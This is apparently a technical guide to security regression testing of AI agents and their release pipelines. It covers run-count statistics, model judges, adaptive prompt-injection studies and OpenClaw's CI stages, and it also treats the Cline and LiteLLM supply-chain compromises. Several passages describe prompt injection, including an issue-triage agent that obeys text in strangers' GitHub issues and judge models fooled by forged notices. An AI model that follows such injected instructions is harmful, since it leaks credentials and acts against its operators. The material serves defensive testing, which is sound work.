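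A forbidden call, or a canary (a planted secret) that reaches an outside server, is much less open to interpretation. TDDF, a smaller open-source harness, hosts its traps on local web servers and runs the agent as a separate process. If the agent leaks the secret, one of those servers receives it, regardless of what the agent writes about it.

Some harm involves no forbidden call, as with the yahoofinance skill. Whether sharing data counts as a leak can also depend on who receives it. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, tested agents on 12 routine tasks for risks that included sharing internal information with outsiders. A canary search can find the information in a message but can't always show whether the recipient was entitled to it. The institutes warn that automated and human evaluators may disagree for this reason.

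In such cases the tester needs people or a second model to judge the run. Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test* has a model judge every reply from a support chatbot, which is reasonable when the bot produces only replies. For agents with tools, it is better to check the run with a program first. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, does this and sends only ambiguous runs to a judge. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses a judge for 250 tasks, but for 50 others it checks whether the agent clicked inside a malicious pop-up.

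A judging model can fall for the attack too, because it reads the same hostile text as the agent. *Risky-Bench* (2026) therefore warns its judge that certain notices in the tool results are forged. The judge's verdicts also need to be checked against human ones. In *MobileWorldSafety*, a human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs, or 92.1%. With so few runs, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the hostile text, which a canary in the prompt would settle.

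When failures are rare, a judge can raise more false alarms than real ones, just as a scanner can when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 1% of 300 runs fail, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 5% of the clean runs. It would flag about 3 real failures and 15 clean runs. Someone has to read all the flagged runs, and a sample of the others in case the judge missed a failure. The team should also pin the judge's version, or they may mistake a change in the judge for a new fault in the agent.

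### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that succeeds in 5% of runs therefore has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never succeeding in 20 runs.

The same formula gives an upper limit for the failure rate after *n* clean runs. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which so many clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

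(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs this is 13.9%, so a tester who has seen no failures in 20 runs can say only that the failure rate is probably below 14%. For small rates the limit is close to 3/*n*, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 runs (exactly 299).

A test can also allow a few failures if it includes more runs. The table shows how many runs support each limit at 95% confidence.

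| Failure rate below | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

Strict tests also reject good releases. A release with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it would fail at least once in 299 runs about 78% of the time. Results that neither clearly pass nor clearly fail need their own verdict, as they did in the PraisonAI tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates a confidence interval and returns PASS if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold, FAIL if it is all on the wrong side, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise. With a failure limit of 15%, an agent that fails 10% of its runs gets INCONCLUSIVE after 50 or 100 runs and PASS after 200.

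Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 300 runs of one scenario would cost $1,500 to $4,500. But his own experiments, with simpler agents, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each.

The threshold should depend on what the attack could do and how often an attacker can try. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 hostile emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. If the effect is serious, such as sending out a private key, no practical number of runs can show that the model alone is safe enough. The platform has to block the action in code, and tests with a mock model can check that block. A failure limit of a few per cent is then reasonable for the live model, because the model is a second line of defence.

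These calculations treat the runs as independent draws from one scenario. Three hundred runs of a single attack text show how the model handles that text but reveal little about how it handles others. If a tester runs 30 texts ten times each and sees three failures, the overall rate is 1%, but all three may come from one text that succeeded in 30% of its runs. The tester should therefore list results for each text as well as in total.

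### Comparing two releases

Suppose the old release fails 2 of 100 runs and the new one fails 8 of 100. Fisher's exact test, which Bhardwaj recommends for such comparisons, gives the probability that the new release would have at least 8 of the 10 failures if both releases were equally vulnerable. That probability is 5.03%, just above the usual 5% cut-off, even though the new release failed four times as often.

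Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing got worse. By Bhardwaj's formula, a team needs about 222 runs of each release for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 8%, and about 7,600 for a rise from 22% to 24%. Bhardwaj's rule therefore gives PASS only if the comparison had enough runs to detect a change of the size that matters, and INCONCLUSIVE if it did not.

Running both releases on the same attack texts can make the comparison more sensitive. McNemar's test then counts only the texts on which the releases' results differ. Suppose 9 texts work only on the new release and 2 work only on the old one. If neither release is worse, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in the same direction is 3.3%. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which uses this test on coding agents, notes that it treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't show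 how much a repeated run would differ. The study therefore repeated some runs, and a security team should too.

A large suite will also produce false alarms. With 50 independent scenarios, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% if nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 50 p-values with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on. The correction makes real regressions harder to detect, so for the most dangerous scenarios it may be better to accept some false alarms and investigate them.

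Comparing each release only with the one before could also miss a failure rate that rises slightly each time, because each increase could be too small to detect. Each release should therefore meet the fixed threshold as well.

### Rerunning until green

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens agent tests to flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. Developers often rerun a flaky test and accept a pass, but doing this with a security test discards the finding. If the hostile text made the agent send out the canary once, the attack works, and a later clean run shows only that it doesn't work every time.

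Reruns also make a flawed agent more likely to pass. An agent that fails 5% of its runs has about a 36% chance of completing a batch of 20 without a failure. If the team allows three attempts and accepts any clean batch, that chance rises to 74%. For an agent that fails 10% of its runs, it rises from 12% to 32%.

To avoid this, the team writes down the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before it starts, and counts every completed run. It may discard a run that broke down for technical reasons, such as a network outage, but only under a rule that doesn't depend on whether the attack worked. The team can add runs after an inconclusive result only if it planned for that in advance, and it must keep the earlier runs in the count.

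With a sequential test, a team can validly check the results after every run. Bhardwaj uses one devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which adds up the evidence for two possible failure rates and stops when it clearly favors one. Suppose a team wants to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. It can accept the release after 72 clean runs, or after 111 clean runs if there is one failure. It can reject the release after two failures in the first 8 runs or three in the first 48. Acceptance means that a 5% failure rate is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is below 1%.

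Teams should calculate the expected number of runs themselves. In Bhardwaj's example, the test takes an average of 34 runs to detect a drop in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, but the formula in the same paper gives about 54.

### Why a fixed set of attack texts loses value

A release can also pass every scenario because its developers, or the people who trained the model, have already seen the attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with standard attack texts and then with texts that a model rewrote based on which attempts had worked. One filter, PIGuard, blocked all the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. Defences that limit what the agent may do held up better in some cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a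 small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%.

Those are old or small models, but the gap remains on current ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest between human attackers. Against an adaptive attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each, and in 66 when it had up to 320. The researchers turned off the defences outside the model and used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so the figures don't show how often Google's products fail.

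The result also depended on the attacker. With any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A team that tests with a weak attacker may therefore see a perfect score that a stronger attacker would lower, so teams should report the attacker and its number of attempts with any resistance figure.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures showing that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeed far more often when they are repeated. They succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, which is another reason to report each scenario's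 results separately.

Tests that use an adaptive attacker also need a positive control. *RAISED* (2026) describes runs in which the attacking program got no signal to learn from and so never improved. The paper rightly does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. Before relying on a clean result, the tester should check that the same attacker succeeds against a build without the defence.

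Fixed attack texts are useful for checking that an old attack hasn't started working again. A suite can run them on every candidate release, add a fresh adaptive search with a set number of attempts, and keep any text that succeeds. But texts found by attacking the old release are biased against it, because the search selected texts that worked there, some of them by luck. A new release will tend to look safer on them even if it isn't. To compare the two releases fairly, the tester runs a separate search against each, with the same attacker and the same number of attempts.

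### Vulnerabilities that pass through model output

When a live run fails, the trace contains the harmful tool call, and the tester can replay that call without the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run and later replays chosen parts of it, such as the model's replies, while the rest runs live with new code. On six recorded failures, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed once a guard was added. The benchmark is small and uses simulated models, but the method gives developers a test that returns the same result every time.

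In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (May 2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues used fixed model output for the same reason. The study covers flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model, for instance when a program runs code or a database query that the model wrote. Of 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI-related software, only 41 were of this kind, and about half of those were critical.

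The researchers asked five coding agents, each tested with up to four models, to repair these flaws. A patch had to block several variants of the attack and pass functional tests, which act as positive controls. On average, about 26% of the attempts succeeded.

A patch needs both security and functional tests, because many patches pass only one kind. The agents in the study produced 201 successful patches and 469 that failed. Of the failed patches, 219 left the hole open but kept normal functions intact, and 120 closed the hole but broke something else. Those 339 patches are 72.3% of the failures and about half of all the patches. The study's summary gives 72.3% as a share of the generated patches, without limiting it to the failed ones.

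In one case, LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and a hostile query could create files on the server. A coding agent's fix blocked queries containing certain words, so it also rejected harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. The project's developers instead had the database block the dangerous operation.

The other example, from the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT, involved hostile web code in a model's reply. The coding agent's patch cleaned replies on the usual path and stopped three variants of the attack, but messages the program had already formatted took another path and reached the screen unchanged. The official fix cleans every message at the point of display. A test at that point covers both paths, whatever the model writes.

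## OpenClaw's release pipeline: where the tests run

A regression test protects users only if it runs before a faulty version ships. OpenClaw runs its tests through continuous integration (CI), which starts automated jobs when a developer opens a pull request (a proposed change), merges it into `main`, or prepares a release. Releases normally come from the `main` branch.

The table shows OpenClaw's pipeline stages in late November 2026, based on its *CI pipeline* and *Scheduled and maintenance workflows*. The last two columns are suggestions for where to run security tests, given how fast the tests are, whether they produce the same result every time, and whether they need real credentials.

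| Stage | What OpenClaw runs | Security tests that belong there | Credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull request | Static checks, tests chosen from the changed files, a small fixed smoke test, and scans for private keys and unsafe workflow files | Quick tests with a mock model, such as scope combinations, sender checks and SSRF addresses | None |
| Push to `main` | The same two scans, and guards that compare the new commit with the one before | A check that nobody has deleted a security test or loosened its expected result | None |
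| Hourly | The main test suite on Linux, Windows and macOS, all plug-in tests, security code scans, and an upgrade | Slower tests with a fixed result, such as containers, real shells, restarts and DNS rebinding | None |
| Nightly | Live chat services, live models, installers, and a dependency audit | Attacks on a live model, judged by a failure rate set in advance | Test accounts only |
| Before release | Package installation, upgrades, and further Docker and compatibility tests | Every test with a fixed result, run on the exact package | Test accounts, with publishing rights in a separate job |

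The comparison guards have to run on each push because the hourly run would compare `main` with itself and find no change. OpenClaw also rehearses its full release validation on `main` every three hours, although it calls this run "nightly".

### Choosing tests from the changed files

Running every test on every pull request would be slow, so a job called `preflight` selects which tests to run. It starts from the import graph, the record of which files load which others. If a change touches one file, `preflight` looks for tests that load that file directly or through other files.

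A change can break code that the import graph doesn't connect to it, because a program may load a module only when needed, start a separate process, or read a file from disk. For example, OpenClaw's gateway loads its shutdown code only when it shuts down, so the graph doesn't fully connect that code with the tests that depend on it.

OpenClaw's *Scope selection* describes several safeguards against missing relevant tests. Developers mark some tests as protected regressions, which `preflight` can select even when the change belongs to another part of the code. They also write explicit watches, which link a file to a test that the graph would miss. For instance, a change to the code that admits agents' stored logins selects a set of gateway start-up tests. If `preflight` can't determine which files changed or can't limit the selection, it fails the build.

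A watch exists only where somebody has noticed a gap. To look for other gaps, a developer can remove a security check on a scratch branch and see whether `preflight` selects the test that should detect the removal. Running quick tests on every pull request is simpler than selecting them. The 64 scope combinations from the pairing tests, for example, would add little time.

Some tests no longer run on ordinary pull requests, including the Windows and macOS tests, browser tests against a real gateway, and the update test. The macOS app's tests of the shared command policy now wait for the hourly run, so a developer could break the app's command check and merge the change before any of them ran. The wait can exceed an hour because GitHub may delay or drop scheduled runs when it is busy.

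### Testing the package and the upgrade

Most CI tests run on the source code, but users install a package built from it, and the two can differ. Garware unpacked PraisonAI's published packages and found that the version recorded as fixed lacked the security check.

OpenClaw's *Release validation workflows* describes how OpenClaw builds one candidate package, records its SHA-256 hash, and runs the installation, upgrade and container tests on that same file. The test code comes from a trusted revision chosen separately from the candidate. This lets current tests run on older versions, and it should stop a candidate from weakening the tests it must pass. Most of the package tests cover installation, updates and plug-ins. One, `plugin-binding-command-escape`, appears from its name to test a security boundary.

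The hourly update test installs the latest published version of OpenClaw, sets up two artificial agents, and has that version's updater install the candidate. The test passes if the update finishes, the candidate is running and ready, and certain warnings do not appear. Using the published version's updater matters because that is the code on users' machines when an update begins, and a test that used the candidate's updater could miss an incompatibility. A weekly run covers more old versions.

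In September, OpenClaw ran its main upgrade test on pull requests that touched the updater or stored data. By November, even a change to the updater reached `main` without that test being run.

These tests mainly check that the installation still works. A security version would give the old installation some restrictions and check that they survive the update:

| On the old version | Must not happen after the update | Must still work |
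| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator permits one chat sender | Another sender reaches the agent | The permitted sender gets through |
| A device has read access, and the operator has revoked another | The first device changes a setting, or the revoked one connects | The first device reads the status |
| The operator disables a plug-in | Its code runs | An enabled plug-in runs |
| The command allowlist has one entry | A different command runs | The permitted command runs |
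| Only the owner can read the credential files | A second account on the machine reads them | The gateway reads them |

The tester should create the old configuration with the old version's commands, as OpenClaw does. That configuration will lack any setting that developers added later, so the test will show which default the new version applies when a setting is missing.

### New, pre-existing and unknown failures

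A test may fail on a pull request because somebody else broke `main`. According to OpenClaw's *CI pipeline jobs*, a report compares each failed job with the latest completed hourly run on `main`, including the error messages where possible. The report labels the failure "pre-existing" if the same job failed in that run, "new" if the job passed or failed differently, and "unknown" if there is no usable comparison.

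The label alone doesn't let a pull request merge. A narrower rule can excuse some failures if the full error matches the one on `main` and the pull request changed neither the test nor the code that the test directly covers. This exception doesn't apply to changes to workflows, configuration or dependencies.

Security tests should not be eligible for the rule that excuses failures already present on `main`. Suppose a test checks ten endpoints in order and stops at the first failure. If endpoint 3 is already open on `main`, a pull request that opens endpoint 7 produces the same error about endpoint 3, and the rule could excuse the pull request. Reporting a separate result for each endpoint would avoid this. A pre-existing security failure also means that `main` may be vulnerable now, so it should delay the next release until somebody investigates.

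### Flaky tests and waivers

OpenClaw treats ordinary CI results as advisory when it publishes to npm or ClawHub. The required checks cover where the package came from, whether its contents are intact, and whether it installs and upgrades correctly. Under its policy, flaky tests never block publication, but a passing rerun doesn't prove a fix.

This is reasonable for a test that sometimes times out while drawing a menu. But the same rule would let OpenClaw publish a version in which an ordinary test had just shown an unapproved device getting admin access. Security tests need a stricter policy:

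1. If the forbidden effect appears once, treat it as a finding, however many later runs are clean. It may come from a race between two requests, such as the one that could exceed OpenClaw's cap on pending pairings.
2. Rerun a test only if the set-up or the positive control failed, and keep every result.
3. If the result is still inconclusive, block the release until somebody repairs the test or approves a waiver.

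Live-model tests are the exception to the first rule, since they allow a set number of failures.

A waiver lets a release go ahead without passing one named test. It should record the reason, the person responsible, what protects users in the meantime, and an expiry date. Someone other than the author of the change should approve the waiver. After the expiry date, the build fails again. To check this, the tester moves the build's clock past that date.

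OpenClaw has a waiver for the soak, one of its stable release checks. The waiver applies only while a repository variable holds the approved text. This prevents anyone from quietly rewording the waiver, but it lasts until somebody changes the variable. An expiry date would force someone to decide whether to renew it.

Old waivers also need to be removed. OpenClaw keeps a list of source files that may exceed its length limit, and a guard fails if the list grows or contains entries that no longer apply. The same kind of guard would work for security waivers. It should fail if a waived test now passes reliably or no longer exists.

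### Tests for vulnerabilities under embargo

Attackers can learn about an unfixed vulnerability from a waiver in a public repository, the name of a new test, or a public log of that test failing. During an embargo, when maintainers keep a vulnerability secret while they prepare a fix, they need to keep the regression test secret too.

The maintainers can keep the fix and its test in a private repository and run the test on a private machine against both the vulnerable version and the corrected package. That machine needs no publishing rights.

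Attackers can find many vulnerabilities by comparing the old code with the new, so the maintainers should publish the fixed source and the package together. They can hold back the test for a few more days while operators update. During that time, another developer might undo the fix without knowing what it was for, so the maintainers need to run the private test on every release candidate. They should set a date for moving it to the public suite, or it may stay on one person's machine and never run again.

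### Cline and LiteLLM: releases that skipped the tests

Attackers who can publish a package don't need to find a flaw in its code. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the npm command-line package for Cline, an AI coding tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only change was an install script that put the latest version of OpenClaw on the user's machine. The copy of OpenClaw was genuine, so the attack delivered no malware. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

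The main program was identical to the one in the previous release, so every test of Cline's behaviour could have passed. The tests may not have run at all, because anyone with the token could publish to npm without going through Cline's pipeline.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* links the theft to a prompt injection flaw that researcher Adnan Khan found in Cline's automation. An AI agent sorted Cline's GitHub issues, so it read strangers' text inside the project's pipeline.

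The attack on LiteLLM five weeks later did deliver malware, which stole credentials. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the Python package registry, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon after. According to NHS Digital, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Integrity360 reports that researchers at FutureSearch noticed the malware because a mistake in it crashed one of their systems.

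LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner in its CI, according to the company summary in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Customers who used the official Docker image were safe because it installed pinned versions of its dependencies.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, which fits the longer period better. Operators should therefore check which version they installed rather than rely on the 40-minute figure.

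LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March, built by a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks. On 21 October, attackers compromised the release pipeline again. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that version 1.107.0 carried malware that stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools. This time the attackers also published to the Docker registry, so using the official image was no longer enough to protect users.

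### Protecting the pipeline

The Cline and LiteLLM attacks show the need for four controls. The first is to keep secrets away from untrusted changes. OpenClaw's security review runs trusted code from the main repository and doesn't execute anything from the contributor. Several of OpenClaw's pull request jobs can read shared caches but not write to them, so an outsider can't use those jobs to put altered files in a cache that a trusted job later uses.

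OpenClaw has an AI agent that reads GitHub activity, much as Cline did. It forwards titles and short excerpts, and its documentation warns developers to treat them as untrusted data. The model may still follow an instruction in a title, so the important protection is to deny the agent access to publishing credentials.

The workflow files that define the jobs also need auditing, because one changed line can give an untrusted job access to a secret. OpenClaw scans changed workflow files on every pull request with a tool called zizmor. The security team must also approve changes to its most sensitive policy files. OpenClaw acknowledges that the rest of its security review has a weakness, because another workflow with a write token can publish the same approval status.

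Pinning a dependency means fixing the exact version of an outside tool, preferably by its hash. OpenClaw pins the JavaScript runtime it uses in tests, with separate hashes for the archive and the program inside. Security scanners need pinning too, since LiteLLM's attackers appear to have got in through one. A scanner should also run in a job that has no publishing token, because even a pinned version may contain malware.

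Pinning can also keep an old vulnerability in place. In July, OpenClaw's *CI pipeline* listed a dependency audit on every pull request. OpenClaw now runs the audit daily and before releases. Known malware can block a release, but ordinary vulnerabilities produce only a warning. Moving the audit out of pull requests makes sense because a new advisory is usually unrelated to the change under review. Before a release, a serious vulnerability should require a fix or a dated waiver.

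Signed provenance records which source code and workflow produced a package. According to Miggo, Cline now publishes packages with signed provenance from GitHub Actions. It uses OIDC, which gives each run a short-lived identity instead of a stored token. But provenance helps users only if their installer checks it. Even that check might not have flagged the October LiteLLM release, because the attackers had compromised the pipeline that would have signed it.

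A team can test these controls on a copy of the repository with canary secrets and a throwaway package name:

| Attacker's input | Forbidden effect | Positive control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pull request from an outside account searches its job for secrets | A canary appears in the log or leaves the machine | A trusted job can read the canary |
| The same pull request tries to alter a shared cache | A trusted job uses the altered file | A trusted job can save and restore a cache |
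| An issue tells the triage agent to run a command, and a mock model obeys | The command reaches a canary credential | The agent can label the issue |
| A change gives an untrusted job access to a canary secret | It merges without the security team's approval | It merges after approval |
| A local registry serves an altered tool under the pinned version | The job runs the tool | The original tool runs |
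| Somebody publishes from a laptop with an old token | The registry accepts the package | The release workflow can publish it |

A separate program should also watch the public registry and raise an alarm for any version that doesn't match a release run and its recorded hash. This check could have flagged Cline 2.3.0 soon after publication, but it can't detect a malicious package that comes from the project's own pipeline. To catch those, the program can install each new version on a disposable machine and record which programs the package starts and which addresses it contacts.

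### What the gates cost and catch

Critics of release gates usually object that they slow down development and make people trust a green result too much. OpenClaw's experience supports the first concern. It moved tests out of pull requests because they were often the slowest jobs and overlapped with other checks. Its full validation job has a time limit of 12 hours. OpenClaw aims to finish validation in about 20 minutes and publish within an hour, but says it needs timing evidence before it can claim either.

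After OpenClaw moved its architecture checks from pull requests to the hourly run, four import cycles (files that load each other in a circle) and two violations of its database query rules reached `main`. OpenClaw then restored these checks to pull requests. In hourly runs, the two import checks had taken about 14 and 57 seconds and the database check about 35, not counting set-up. The problems that reached `main` weren't necessarily security flaws, but they show that a check of a minute or less can be worth running before a merge.

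A green result can also cover less than it appears to. If a newer hourly run replaces a waiting iOS job, OpenClaw's overall check can still pass, with a notice that a later run will test iOS. Someone who checks only for green could miss that notice, and OpenClaw documents that the pass doesn't validate the skipped revision. LiteLLM was compromised a second time less than seven months after it rebuilt its pipeline, which is a stronger reason not to rely on the gates alone.

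Slow tests that block a release do the most harm when attackers are exploiting a flaw and users are waiting for the fix. This is the best argument for OpenClaw's decision to make ordinary tests advisory at publication. A short list of quick security tests could still be required, along with the package and upgrade tests and the new fix's own regression test. The rest can finish after an emergency release.

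There is much less evidence about how many security flaws each stage catches. A team can collect its own evidence by recording, for each real failure of a security test, which stage found it and whether the same test could have run at an earlier stage. If the hourly run keeps finding flaws that a one-minute test would have caught, that test should run on pull requests.
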